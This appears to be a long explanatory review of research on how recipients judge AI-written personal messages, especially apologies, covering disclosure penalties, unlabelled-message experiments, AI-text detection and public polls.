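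An apology works partly in the same way, because a good one is hard to write without understanding what went wrong. Wojtowicz and DeDeo use four requirements from Lazare (2005). The apology has to make clear who wronged whom, describe what happened in detail, recognise the harm and accept that the behaviour broke a norm. Maya can't do this without thinking about the evening from Tom's side. If she does it well, he learns that she understands what he needed, and he can see from the trouble she took that she values the friendship enough not to do it again.

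Wojtowicz and DeDeo argue that both parts are necessary. A heartfelt apology for the wrong thing fails, and so does an accurate one that looks dashed off. This helps explain why the Peabody email was received so badly. The office had skipped the effort of writing it, and its mistake about the number of shootings suggested that it didn't know what had happened.

A language model can weaken both parts. If Maya had promised to give a toast at the dinner, an apology that mentioned the toast would once have shown that she remembered her promise. Now an AI agent with access to her messages could find the promise for her.

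Wojtowicz and DeDeo argue that mental effort used to be an unusually dependable signal because people have a limited supply of it and cannot buy more. A rich friend can easily afford expensive flowers but has no more hours of attention to give than a poor friend. AI weakens that limit by producing text that looks as if someone gave it attention.

Mental proof matters most, they add, where people have no other reason to trust each other, such as a reputation. The penalty should then be largest between strangers and smallest between old friends. Apologies are a partial exception, because the sender has just done something to lose the other person's trust. The evidence on this is thin. Khadpe and colleagues told participants that John was a friend and that their bond had "grown strong over time", and the AI label still made his apology seem much less warm. But participants only read about this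 friendship, so the study is a weak test of how real friends would react.

### Low effort as a sign of indifference

According to the signalling account, the ChatGPT apology leaves Tom without proof that Maya cares. Claessens and colleagues go further and argue that people take the lack of effort as evidence that the sender cares less. They accept that people value time and energy for their own sake, but think low effort matters mainly because people infer from it that the sender is less authentic and less invested in the task. Jim Everett, one of the researchers, told the University of Kent that AI use makes people think "you care less about the task and what it represents".

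This explains why using AI for practical tasks attracts so little criticism. Having ChatGPT write something suggests that you wanted it done quickly. That hurts nobody's feelings if it's computer code, but it can hurt your partner if it's your wedding vows, because vows are supposed to show that you care.

Readers' descriptions of senders partly support this explanation. When participants in Zhu and Molnar's experiment knew AI had written a message, they described the sender as "lazy" and "insincere", according to the University of Michigan. When they believed a person had written the same text, they used words like "genuine" and "thoughtful". "Insincere" is a stronger criticism than "lazy", because someone who puts little effort into an apology may still mean it.

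Even a little help can cause this reaction. VICE's *Your Friends Will Hate You If You Use AI to Write Texts* describes an Ohio State University experiment in which 208 adults imagined writing to a good friend, Taylor, about a need for emotional support, a conflict with a colleague or an upcoming birthday. They thought much less of Taylor when Taylor had used an AI tool to edit the reply than when Taylor had written it alone. Editing usually saves less effort than drafting, so participants were probably reacting to more than the time Taylor saved. The result also suggests that friends may not share the tolerance for light help that Glikson and Asscher found among colleagues.

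If Tom thinks less of Maya because he infers from her use of ChatGPT that she doesn't care, a good reason for using it should block that inference. But good reasons didn't remove the penalty in the study by Claessens and colleagues. This is a problem for the indifference explanation, though participants may not have found the reasons convincing.

Readers also mark down AI writing when they have no relationship with the author. The University of Michigan's business school describes 16 experiments on creative writing, with 27,000 participants, in which readers found identical work less authentic and enjoyed it less when they believed AI was involved. Changing the story's perspective, making the AI seem more human and presenting the work as a collaboration did not reliably reduce this penalty. Part of the penalty for personal messages may therefore come from a broader dislike of AI writing that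 has little to do with friendship.

That dislike may not extend to plain information. *Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings* (Hedrih, 2026) reports a German experiment in which an AI label barely changed how people rated a short text on nutrition. This evidence is weakened because only about 42% of the people who read the labelled text reported that it had mentioned a source.

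### Weak evidence or bad evidence

Khadpe and colleagues ran two studies, with 399 participants in total, to find out whether an AI label counts against the sender or only makes the message less informative about them. In either case, the sender, John, should seem less warm when he apologises with AI. (Warmth, in social psychology, is the judgement of whether someone means well, and covers kindness and trustworthiness.) If the label counts against him, he should seem colder whatever he writes, but if it only makes his messages less informative, he should seem less cold when he blames the participant.

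To measure how much a message reveals, Khadpe and colleagues adapted a method from Skowronski and Carlston, who in 1987 published questions such as whether an honest person would ever steal money from a roommate's wallet, and whether a dishonest person would. People answer each question on a scale from 1, extremely unlikely, to 9, extremely likely. The signal-validity score of the behaviour for a trait is then:

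score = rating for a person with the trait ÷ (that rating + rating for a person with the opposite trait)

Suppose someone rates the honest person at 1 and the dishonest person at 6. The score for honesty is 1 ÷ (1 + 6) = 1/7, or 0.14, and the score for dishonesty is 6/7, or 0.86, so stealing from the wallet is strong evidence of dishonesty. A score of 0.5 would mean no evidence either way.

In the first study, Khadpe and colleagues asked whether a warm person would ever communicate the way John did, and whether a cold person would. The average scores for warmth were:

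| Message from John | No label | AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Blame | 0.39 | 0.50 |

Without the label, the apology scored 0.75, the score a participant would produce by giving the warm person a 9 and the cold person a 3. With the label, the score fell to 0.50, so on average participants learned nothing from the same words about whether John was warm or cold.

The blame score also moved towards 0.5, as the weak-evidence explanation predicts, but this change could be due to chance. The study could easily have missed a real effect of this size, because each group had only about 30 people and the statistical test was strict, correcting for comparisons among all four groups.

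In the second study, the label made John seem less warm when he sent thanks or an apology, but not when he bragged or blamed. This is good evidence that using AI doesn't count against a person in everything they write. The label made John seem slightly warmer when he bragged or blamed, but those gains could be chance, so they are only weak evidence that AI help makes unkind messages seem less unkind.

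Khadpe and colleagues then asked the people who had seen a label why they thought John had used AI. They sorted the 139 answers into five reasons, and some answers contained two. Needing help to find the right words came up 73 times, the sensitivity of the topic 30 times, lack of time 22 times, laziness 11 times and a lack of regard for the other person 9 times. These answers fit poorly with the indifference explanation, since only 20 of the 145 reasons suggest that John didn't care, even if we count laziness.

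These answers are more charitable than the ones Zhu and Molnar received, perhaps partly because Khadpe and colleagues asked what led John to use AI, which invites people to think of excuses. Nakano and colleagues asked a more open question, and relatively few of their participants mentioned effort. Participants gave 929 explanations of why their opinion of an author had or hadn't changed. They complained about a lack of effort in 103 of these and said the occasion was wrong for AI in 82.

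*U-M study finds people trust AI hostility more than positivity* (Dunn, 2026) reported in December on University of Michigan research in which people doubted whether an AI-written message was genuine more often when it was positive than when it was negative. This suggests that AI help doesn't weaken all evidence of a sender's feelings equally, and the difference may be about motive. Someone who wants forgiveness or a second date has a reason to fake warmth, but few people have a reason to fake contempt for a friend. A person who sends an AI-written insult has also chosen to send it, and that choice reveals a lot even if a model supplied the words.

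This fits the results for John, whose blame lost less of its force than his apology did. The best version of the weak-evidence explanation is probably that AI help weakens evidence of warmth a lot and evidence of coldness only a little.

### Passing off words as one's own

None of the explanations so far requires Maya to have been dishonest, but many people would say she was. A text from Maya's phone implies that she wrote it, so if ChatGPT did, she has let Tom believe something false. Setionago (2026) reports in *Study reveals a double standard in how we view AI-assisted communication* that people generally prefer others to be open about using AI to communicate. Senders often aren't open about it. Farooq and colleagues cite research by Draxler and colleagues, who found that writers feel little ownership of AI-generated text but still declare themselves its authors.

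The newsletter Science Says describes six experiments on messages from companies, with more than 2,200 participants. AI authorship more than doubled participants' moral disgust at messages signed by a person. For a message about a sales manager's return to work, it raised disgust by 64% when the message was emotional but by only 15.9% when it was factual. People seem to have minded a false claim to feelings more than being misled about who wrote the message. Otherwise, the factual version should have bothered them nearly as much. These percentages call for some caution because they are relative increases, and the disgust may still have been mild.

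The main objection to the deception explanation is that Claessens and colleagues found a penalty even for people who were open about using AI. Readers of a label like John's may assume that someone else added it and that John would have kept quiet, but that can't explain the penalty for people who disclosed their AI use themselves.

People appear to lose trust when others learn they used AI, and to lose more if they hid it. In 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann, trust fell most when someone else revealed that a person had used AI, according to Lee.

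Schilke and Reimann offer a different explanation. According to *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), they argue that disclosing AI use lowers trust because it makes the person's conduct seem less legitimate, meaning less in line with what people consider proper. Disclosure lowered trust whether or not participants already suspected AI.

The reason people object affects whether the penalty will last. If they object because AI-written messages are not yet normal to send, the penalty should shrink as more people send them. If they object because words that take little effort prove nothing, it should persist, since wider use won't make AI apologies any harder to write.

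### Cards, ghostwriters, dyslexia and translation

People display greeting cards even though a stranger wrote the verse and thousands of others bought the same one, which is difficult to explain if words must be the sender's own. Cards don't deceive anyone, because everyone knows that a company writes the verses. But openly labelled AI messages don't deceive anyone either, and experiments show that they still lower the sender's standing, so deception can't fully explain the effect.

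The effort explanation fits cards better, because the sender's effort goes into remembering the date, going to a shop, choosing a card and posting it, rather than into the words. That would also explain why a handwritten line inside means more than the printed verse. The weak-evidence explanation fits too. Nobody credits the sender with the verse, so remembering who wrote it doesn't change anyone's opinion of the sender, whereas Tom credits Maya with the words of a text until he learns otherwise. Claessens and colleagues could say that sending a card is customary and so doesn't suggest indifference, although a card that arrives three weeks late might.

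These explanations also apply to human ghostwriters. In Edmond Rostand's play *Cyrano de Bergerac*, Cyrano writes love letters to Roxane in the name of the tongue-tied Christian. All of the explanations predict that Roxane will think less of Christian when she finds out, because he took little trouble, he may not care enough to try, the letters are evidence of Cyrano's feelings and not his own, and he lied. So if people mind help from a chatbot more than help from a person, they must be objecting to something about AI itself.

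Getting help from a person can also be embarrassing or expensive in ways that using a chatbot isn't. If Maya asks a friend to read her apology before she sends it, she has to admit to the friend what she did, and that may show Tom how much she wants to get it right. Hiring a professional to write a wedding speech costs money, but Wojtowicz and DeDeo's theory implies that paying for the speech can show the couple only that the speaker cares about them, not that the speaker knows them.

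Suppose Maya is dyslexic. Writing three clear sentences may take her longer than it takes Tom to write a page, so apparent effort is a misleading signal even without AI. A reader who judges care by polish will underestimate how much she cares. If she writes her own apology and a program corrects the spelling, she has done nothing wrong under the deception explanation, because she is still the author, and little is lost under the effort explanation, because she still did the thinking. Wojtowicz and DeDeo use the same reasoning to explain why Glikson and Asscher found no loss of authenticity from light use of AI tools.

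Heavier help is riskier for a dyslexic sender. If AI help lowers her standing because it suggests indifference, the recipient should forgive her once he knows why she used it. But in the study by Claessens and colleagues, good reasons didn't protect people from participants' negative judgments. In Khadpe and colleagues' study, half of the reasons participants gave for John's use of AI were that he needed help with words, which is roughly what a dyslexic sender would want people to think. The AI label still lowered ratings of his warmth when he apologised. It also lowered ratings of his competence, which dyslexic people have probably had questioned often already.

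When a program translates a message, it produces all the words but the sender supplies all the thoughts, unlike when a chatbot writes an apology from a one-line prompt. If Tom's cousin in Lisbon writes him a long letter in Portuguese and has a program translate it into English, she has still made the effort and shown what she knows about him. None of the explanations predicts much loss of standing, as long as Tom knows the program only translated the letter. He couldn't learn that from a vague label such as "written with the help of AI".

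Translation makes the tone of a message uncertain. Khadpe and colleagues cite research by Hohenstein and Jung, who found that people who knew AI had helped with messages held the sender less responsible when a conversation went badly. They called AI a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. Tom can blame the program if a sentence in the cousin's letter sounds rude, but he may also wonder whether an unusually tender sentence came from the program.

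Americans seem to see translation as a milder kind of help, since every age group in YouGov's April 2026 poll was more open to AI translation than to AI-written emails.

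## Experiments in which readers are not told

Maya's apology will reach Tom as an ordinary text, probably with no label disclosing the AI. If he wonders whether she used AI, he will have to guess. The experiments on the disclosure penalty measure how people judge a sender once they know about the AI. To learn what people think when they don't know, researchers have to show them AI-written messages without mentioning AI.

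### One email and four explanations

Jiaqi Zhu and Andras Molnar ran such an experiment in November 2024. In *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, 647 American adults recruited through Prolific imagined receiving an email from someone called Alex. Each person saw one of four emails: thanks from a close friend, a nanny's application, a cover letter for a data analyst job, or a colleague's comments on a marketing proposal.

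ChatGPT wrote all four messages, and a reader in 2026 can tell. In the thank-you scenario, Alex has broken a leg and the participant has brought food almost every day for a month. Alex's email opens with "My Dearest Friend" and compares the participant to "a ray of sunshine".

Zhu and Molnar split the participants at random into four groups of about 160. They told one group that Alex had written the email alone, word by word, another that a chatbot had generated the whole email and Alex had changed nothing, and a third that it could be either. The fourth group got no information about who wrote it and went straight to rating Alex, which is roughly Tom's position. Nothing in the recruitment or the instructions mentioned AI, and the survey's title was "Social Perceptions in Interpersonal Communication".

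Everyone rated Alex from 1 to 7 on ten traits, including friendly, sincere, trustworthy, intelligent and diligent. Zhu and Molnar rescaled the ratings within each scenario, so that 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) above it, then averaged the ten.

| What participants knew | Average impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Alex wrote the email | 0.39 |
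| Nothing | 0.43 |
| It could be either | 0.13 |
| AI generated the email | −0.94 |

The disclosure penalty is large, a gap of 1.33 between the top and bottom rows. One participant who knew that AI had written the thank-you email said they would have been "very upset and hurt". But people who weren't told who wrote the email thought as well of Alex as people who knew that Alex had written every word. The difference of 0.04 between those two groups could easily be chance.

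In the two weeks before the survey, 45.7% of the participants had used a chatbot to write or edit a message to someone else.

### How likely readers thought AI was

The group that read "it could be either" allows a calculation. Zhu and Molnar assume that a reader who isn't sure who wrote a message forms an impression somewhere between the two impressions they would form if they were sure. The more likely they think AI is, the closer they get to the worse one:

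I_U = p_H × I_H + p_AI × I_AI

Here I_U is the impression under uncertainty, I_H the impression of someone who certainly wrote the message, and I_AI the impression of someone who certainly had AI generate it. The weights p_H and p_AI are the probabilities the reader gives to each, and they add up to 1. We can therefore replace p_H with 1 − p_AI and solve for the probability of AI:

p_AI = (I_U − I_H) ÷ (I_AI − I_H)

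With the averages from the table, this gives:

p_AI = (0.13 − 0.39) ÷ (−0.94 − 0.39) = −0.26 ÷ −1.33 ≈ 0.195

Zhu and Molnar get 19.4% from the unrounded figures, so even people who had just read that a chatbot might have written the email judged Alex as if the chance were about one in five. The figure was lowest for the cover letter (14.3%) and highest for the nanny's application (23.8%). The cover letter's low figure is odd, since job applicants have an obvious reason to use ChatGPT, but only about 40 people in each group read each email, so the order may be due to chance.

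The same formula gives (0.43 − 0.39) ÷ −1.33, or about −3%, for the people who were told nothing. A probability cannot be negative, so the result is best read as no measurable suspicion. Allowing for chance, the data are consistent with a suspicion of up to about 6%.

Zhu and Molnar consider the uncertain group's impressions too favourable, since almost half of the sample had recently used AI for messages. That comparison is a bit unfair to the participants. The 45.7% is a share of people, not of messages, and it includes people who only had AI edit something, whereas the uncertain group was judging whether an email was written entirely by Alex or entirely by AI. On average, participants had used a chatbot for messages on 2.25 of the previous 14 days, or 16% of days, and presumably not for every message on those days. A guess of 19% may even be too high for messages in general, though it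 was far too low for these emails, all of which ChatGPT had written. Having no suspicion at all is hard to defend in either case.

Participants estimated, on average, that 42.4% of Americans had ever used AI for messages, but only 34.0% of their own friends, relatives and close colleagues. Zhu and Molnar treat both figures as underestimates, because 45.7% of the sample had done so in the previous two weeks. But Prolific participants use chatbots more than the general public, and national polls since then suggest that a fifth to a third of American adults have written emails or messages with AI. Participants therefore probably overestimated use among Americans. People who use AI a lot probably have friends who do too, yet participants thought their friends were less likely to use it than Americans in general.

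Zhu and Molnar raise two other possible explanations for the kind ratings. People may give the sender the benefit of the doubt because they would rather be fooled by a friend than wrongly accuse one. In that case, the calculation understates how much they suspected, because it assumes that their ratings follow the probabilities exactly. Or they may prefer to think that people close to them write their own messages. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Ignorance of the technology is a weaker explanation, since people who knew more about AI did not form different impressions.

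### Apologies, posts and dating profiles

Seven months later the researchers repeated the experiment with 654 other American adults, to see whether suspicion had grown as chatbots became more familiar. *People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages* (Dolan, 2026) describes the new scenarios, which were a social media post about a summer internship, an online dating profile, and text messages apologising for a cancelled dinner, almost the same as Maya's apology.

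Again, people thought much less of the sender only when they knew that AI had written the message.

This time participants also estimated how much time and mental effort the sender had put into the message, and how accurately it reflected the sender's feelings. People who knew about the AI gave lower ratings on all three. People who were told nothing about who wrote it assumed as much mental effort as people who knew the sender had written it. Statistically, the differences in mental effort and accuracy accounted for the whole penalty. This supports the view that AI-written messages disappoint people because they take little effort and reveal little about the sender, but doesn't prove it, because someone who has already decided a sender is insincere may rate the effort lower for that reason.

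Contrary to Molnar's expectation, people who often use AI themselves were no more suspicious than others. Those who used it at least every other day were slightly more forgiving when they knew about the AI, but when they didn't know, they formed essentially the same impressions as people who never used it.

Tom may well wonder whether Maya used ChatGPT if she suddenly calls him her dearest friend. Participants had less reason to wonder this about Alex, an invented character in a survey, and anyone who thought about who had really written the email would have answered "a researcher". As Dolan notes, the study also tested only messages written entirely by AI, in one direction, and only in the United States.

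The experiments are also getting old. The second took place around the middle of 2025, and people have seen a lot of chatbot prose since. Molnar says university teachers are already wary, sometimes to the point of paranoia, and is now testing whether high stakes or a bad personal experience makes other people suspicious too.

### When AI also changes the words

Zhu and Molnar kept the words the same and varied what people knew. In real use, AI also changes the words, and readers may like the new ones better. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) compared what the same people wrote with and without AI, and did not tell readers which was which. Their three studies included 2,939 British writers and 11,091 readers.

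In the main study, 1,501 writers each gave their opinion on three political proposals, such as making COVID-19 vaccination compulsory. For each proposal they did the following:

1. They rated their agreement from 0 to 100.
2. They listed at least two reasons.
3. They wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words.
4. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT produced another paragraph from just one of these: the rating, the reasons or the writer's own paragraph.
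5. They edited the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion.
6. They chose which paragraph they would rather use to explain their opinion to someone.

The writers edited the AI's paragraph only 23% of the time, and mostly changed very little. They preferred it to their own 63% of the time, preferred their own 16% of the time, and had no preference in the remaining cases. They can't have preferred the AI's paragraph to save effort, because they had already written their own. In just over half of the cases where they preferred it, they said it expressed their opinion better than they had.

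More than 10,000 other people then rated ten paragraphs each, judging the text and its writer in 29 respects. Röttger and colleagues left out the cases where the writer had liked the AI's version less, because nobody would send those. They found a difference in all 29. On scales of 0 to 100, readers rated the AI-assisted paragraphs 23.4 points more informative and 9.5 points clearer, and their writers 7.8 points more confident. They also rated the writers as friendlier, more optimistic, less angry, and 4.5 points more extreme in their politics.

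The odds that readers took a writer for a native English speaker were 4.1 times higher when the writer used AI. For example, if half the readers of a writer's own paragraph thought the writer was a native speaker, about 80% of readers of an AI-assisted version would think so. Readers also guessed that the AI-assisted writers were better educated and earned more.

Writers whose own paragraphs made them seem unusually unconfident came across as 18.3 points more confident with AI, while those who already seemed very confident gained only 2.6 points. AI therefore made the writers seem more alike. The effect remained when the AI was only asked to "improve" or "rewrite" a finished paragraph, though it was about half as large as when the AI had only a rating to work from. Maya might therefore come across differently even if she writes the whole apology herself and only asks ChatGPT to tidy it.

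Writers were happy to seem clearer and better informed, but most disliked the idea of seeming more extreme. So Röttger and colleagues warned a new group of writers about these effects before they edited the AI's paragraph and again before they chose. The warnings made no reliable difference to how often writers edited the paragraph or preferred it. People seem willing to accept a portrayal of themselves that they partly object to if it is better written.

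### Trust with money at stake

Most of the experiments so far asked people only for their opinions. Röttger and colleagues also had 802 new readers play a trust game for real money. In each of four rounds, a reader saw a paragraph, received 20p and decided how much of it to give to the paragraph's author. The researchers would triple that sum and the author could return some of it, so a reader who trusted the author would give more.

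Readers gave AI-assisted authors 1.56p more on average, about 8% of the stake. This extra trust amounted to 0.58p where AI had changed readers' impression of the writer only a little, and 2.49p where it had changed it a lot. In a further study with 7,996 readers, the AI-assisted paragraphs also changed people's political opinions more than the writers' own paragraphs did, but only where AI had changed the impression a lot.

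Röttger and colleagues conclude that the distortion produces the extra trust, but AI changes the impression most when the original is weak, so the pairs with the largest changes probably include many poor originals. Part of the extra trust may therefore be a preference for a decent paragraph over a bad one, though the sender benefits either way.

The result may not hold for personal messages, which would be a more serious limitation. An opinion on vaccination is supposed to be clear and well informed, but an apology is supposed to be sincere, and readers might find a polished one a little cold. The readers also knew that the author was another participant in the study, which may have kept them from thinking about AI at all. Still, AI use increased trust in the sender here, where nobody mentioned it, whereas it reduced trust in the experiments that used labels.

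### Can readers tell?

People have trouble recognising AI writing without a label. In 2023, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman published six experiments in which 4,600 participants judged whether people or AI had written short texts in which people present themselves. According to *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, they were right 50–52% of the time, which is about chance. They relied on clues that sound reasonable but don't work. For example, according to *LLM or Human?* (2026), they took personal pronouns as a sign of a human author, but language models can easily use these pronouns too.

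Language models have improved a great deal since those experiments, and readers have had years of practice. Newer tests suggest that the practice hasn't helped most of them much:

- News: *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) collected 2,318 judgments of texts from six families of models, and readers could not tell the AI's articles from human ones, whichever model had written them. They also got worse as they tired.
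- True and false stories: in *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), people recognised 58.6% of the AI texts that contained false information but only 44.6% of those that were accurate. So they took accurate AI text for human writing more often than not.
- Academic writing: *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of such tests, includes one in which 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones. That is better than chance, but they would still have misjudged about four texts in ten.
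- Fiction: Mehrotra (2026), in *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher*, reports that readers struggled to tell AI stories from human ones and often preferred the AI's, until they learned who had written them.

The result for accurate texts is the most relevant to messages. If people partly rely on mistakes to spot AI writing, an AI-written apology that gets the facts right should easily pass as human-written. The Peabody email, which got the number of shootings wrong, would have been more likely to raise doubts.

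Some people can recognise AI-written text, however. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* also cites research in which people who use language models for writing every day identified AI-generated non-fiction with high accuracy and could point to the words that gave it away. Training raises accuracy only to about 55%, and the skill seems to come from spending a lot of time with the tools. This makes Molnar's result about frequent users puzzling, because some of them could presumably have recognised ChatGPT in Alex's email. The difference is probably that detection tests ask people to look for AI and Zhu and Molnar didn't, and even people who are good at spotting AI text may not think to check a thank-you note.

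Software can detect AI text better than most readers can. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) measured how often four detection programs mistook AI text for human writing or human writing for AI text. The best, a commercial program called Pangram, made almost no errors of either kind and remained largely accurate on passages of fewer than 50 words and on text that another program had disguised to avoid detection. The others were less consistent. An earlier academic test found that detectors did only slightly better than chance, so accuracy depends a good deal on the program. Many real messages mix a person's words with a model's, and such text is especially hard to classify, according to Molnar.

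Tom would paste Maya's apology into a detector only if he already suspected her, and most people would find that a strange thing to do to a friend.

None of these tests involved people who knew each other, and nobody seems to have measured how much it would help a reader to have years of the sender's texts for comparison.

### Confidence in spotting AI

YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked 1,122 American adult citizens in August 2025 how often they thought they could tell human-written text from AI-written text. YouGov repeated the question in April 2026.

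| Could tell the difference | August 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 8% | 7% |
| Usually | 25% | 18% |
| Sometimes | 34% | 27% |
| Rarely | 14% | 16% |
| Never | 5% | 12% |
| Not sure | 14% | 20% |

The share who thought they could always or usually tell fell from 33% to 25%, and the share who thought they never could more than doubled. Both changes are larger than the margin of error for the difference between the two polls, about 5.5 points. Confidence also fell for video, photos, voices and music. This suggests that people are becoming more realistic about their abilities, or at least less sure of them.

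The age gap in confidence was still there in April, when 41% of under-30s told YouGov that they could always or usually recognize AI writing, compared with 10% of people aged 65 and older. Some of the young adults' confidence may be justified, since heavy use seems to teach people what AI writing looks like. The poll didn't test anyone's ability, so we can't know how much.

ZINE's *A Report on AI Content Detection & Reality* appears to contradict these figures, finding that 59% of Americans were confident that they could distinguish AI content. YouGov ran that survey too (Wright 2026, *AI Content Detection*). Part of the gap comes from the answer options. ZINE's figures divide everyone into confident (59%) and not confident (41%), while the April poll let people say "sometimes" or "not sure", and nearly half did. Someone who can sometimes tell might well call themselves confident. ZINE's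 question also covered all kinds of AI content, and people are more confident about spotting AI in video than in text.

The same survey found that 61% of Americans come across, several times a week, content that they can't identify as AI or real. Many people must therefore be confident that they can tell the difference, yet regularly unable to. Kennedy and colleagues report that most Americans think it is important to be able to tell AI content from human content, but few feel confident that they can.

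### Why distrust and trust coexist

Half of Americans wouldn't consider having AI write an email, and people think much less of a sender who did. But when nobody mentions AI, readers trust AI-written messages, and may trust them more than what the sender would have written alone.

The best explanation is that people's dislike of AI affects their judgement only when they think of AI, and an ordinary message gives them no reason to. Zhu and Molnar compare this with an experiment that Molnar and others ran in May 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic, in which participants cared about vaccination but didn't consider it unless prompted. Participants judged people who did risky things such as eating indoors at a restaurant. They were harsher on someone they knew to be unvaccinated, but when they had no information about vaccination, they rated the behaviour as no riskier than that of a vaccinated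 person. When the researchers prompted them to think about vaccination, without saying whether the person was vaccinated, they became more critical.

The results for the emails from Alex follow the same pattern. Raising the possibility that Alex had used AI lowered readers' impression of Alex by 0.30 compared with saying nothing, although neither group was told whether Alex had used it.

This also explains a survey result that seems to point the other way. Americans who aren't sure about something they see online are six times as likely to assume it is fake as to assume it is real, according to GovTech's *How likely are Americans to assume online content is fake/AI-generated?* The question covers only cases where people already have doubts. A strange video from an unknown account easily raises doubts, while a friend's text about dinner usually doesn't, so people can be very suspicious of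 the internet while hardly suspecting the messages they receive.

Once readers suspect that AI wrote a message, the text does little to settle the doubt, because most readers can't recognise AI writing and the writing is often good. Readers who go by the text alone tend to trust the sender. Distrust has to come from another cue, such as a label, a confession, or a phrase the sender would never use.

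That makes the present trust fragile. In Zhu and Molnar's model, readers' suspicion affects every sender they are uncertain about, including those who wrote every word themselves. If readers thought any message had an even chance of coming from AI, the average impression of a sender would fall from 0.39 to about −0.28, halfway to the full penalty. Nobody has published a repeat of the no-information test from 2026, so it is unclear how much more suspicious readers have already become.

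## Real conversations and users' own accounts

People who judged the emails from Alex could not write back or ask Alex whether a chatbot had written them, as they could in a real exchange. Experiments with live conversations show how people treat a partner who uses AI, although the partner is usually a stranger. People's accounts of their own relationships are closer to Maya and Tom's situation, but they are harder to check.

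### Strangers and suggested replies

Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, studied one-tap replies like those of Google's Smart Reply. They recruited 219 pairs of workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk and asked each pair to agree on three changes the site should make when clients unfairly reject work. The pairs exchanged about 21 messages in seven minutes. The researchers randomly assigned access to the suggestions, so that both people, only one or neither had them in a given pair. Participants didn't know whether their partner had access or which of their partner's messages were suggested replies.

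Suggestions made up 14.3% of messages. People with access to them sent 10.2% more messages a minute, and their messages were slightly more positive. Their partners didn't write faster but did reply more positively, even in messages they typed themselves.

Working out what the suggestions did to people's opinions of each other is harder, because people chose whether to tap them. Agreeable people might tap more often and be pleasant partners anyway. Hohenstein and colleagues therefore relied on access, which was random:

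1. They compared the ratings of partners who had access with the ratings of partners who didn't.
2. They worked out how much access raised the share of messages that were suggestions.
3. They divided the first difference by the second.

For example, if partners with access scored 1 point higher and a fifth of their messages were suggestions, the estimated effect of going from no suggestions to nothing but suggestions would be 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 points. The method uses access as an instrumental variable and assumes that it affected partners only through the suggestions people sent. Seeing cheerful suggestions might also have changed how people typed their own messages, but those messages were not measurably more positive.

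By this method, using suggestions made people seem more cooperative and closer to their partners. The size of the gain is very uncertain, since the data on cooperation are consistent with a gain anywhere from less than a fifth of the estimate to nearly twice it.

After the conversation, participants read an explanation of smart replies and guessed how often their partner had used them. Those who suspected more use rated their partner as less cooperative, less friendly and more domineering. This held even after Hohenstein and colleagues adjusted for how many suggestions the partner had actually sent.

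The two results are compatible because suspicion was only weakly related to actual use. The correlation was 0.22, so use accounted for about 5% of the variation in suspicion. As with the rental hosts, suspicion may not have caused the bad ratings, since a curt, unhelpful partner may seem more like a machine.

Hohenstein and colleagues also excluded six pairs who had mostly tapped suggestions instead of talking. That is reasonable for a study of conversation, but it means the results describe people who typed most of their own messages.

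In a second experiment, 291 other pairs got either Google's suggestions, only positive suggestions, only negative ones (such as "No you are not") or none. The negative suggestions made conversations more negative than Google's or the positive ones did. But conversations with Google's suggestions weren't reliably more positive than those with none, so the increase in positive language in the first experiment may be small or may depend on the situation.

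### Language models in live conversations

*Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 1,574 Americans chatted online in October 2022 with someone who disagreed with them about gun laws. In some pairs, one person regularly received three new versions of a message they were about to send, written by GPT-3, an OpenAI model that came before ChatGPT. One version restated the partner's point, one acknowledged that the partner's view was legitimate, and one was simply more polite. The person could send any of them, edit them, or keep the original.

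People accepted a rewording two thirds of the time. Their partners, who saw only the messages as sent, rated the conversation about 4 percentage points higher on questions such as whether they felt heard and understood. The partners' willingness to respect their political opponents in general also rose by about 2.5 points, or about 6 points in chats long enough for four rewordings. The model didn't shift anyone's views on guns more than an ordinary chat did. Nearly three months later, the researchers found no lasting effect.

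One suggested phrasing was along the lines of "I can see you care a lot about this issue". A partner would presumably value that sentence less if they learned that GPT-3 had suggested it, but Argyle and colleagues didn't test this.

Group discussions with newer tools went less well. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*, Møller, Romero and colleagues (2025) put 680 Americans into groups of five to discuss cats and dogs, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income, for up to ten minutes each. Some groups had no AI. In each of the other groups, everyone had the same tool, either a chat assistant, conversation starters, feedback on drafts, or suggested replies.

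Every AI tool made comments longer, and none improved readers' opinion of the discussion. Comments in groups with AI drew more dislikes. Participants rated the replies they received lower with every tool except suggested replies, which were rated slightly higher than replies in groups without AI. Participants suspected 13.8% of the others of using AI in groups without a tool, and between 37.7% and 43.6% in groups with one.

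Two differences may explain why readers liked the help in one experiment and not in the other. GPT-3's rewordings were meant to make the partner feel understood, while several of Møller and colleagues' tools mainly helped people say more. Participants in the group discussions also had an AI tool on their own screens, so they had good reason to think about AI when reading other people's comments. The experiments differ in too many ways to tell which mattered more.

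People who suspected AI use in the group discussions also overlooked that most participants used AI to think about what to say rather than to write their comments. In groups with the chat assistant, 94% of participants consulted it at least once, mostly for casual questions and fact checking, but only 13–16% of comments contained text that clearly came from it.

Live studies have also put money at stake. In the trust games in *Writing with AI boosts trust-building efficiency*, people wrote messages with or without AI, and how much recipients knew about this varied by condition. AI help made building trust more efficient. *Human 2.0?*, a review of research on AI and relationships, finds that real-time studies give a more mixed picture than invented scenarios. It attributes people's negative reactions more to the belief that the sender has outsourced personal effort than to AI itself.

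### When someone in distress asks

Trust matters especially in crisis counselling, because a client has to believe that someone is listening. *Are you an AI?* (2026) examines real counselling chats in which clients suspected they were talking to AI. Outcomes were markedly better when counsellors acknowledged the doubt and reassured the client than when they avoided the subject.

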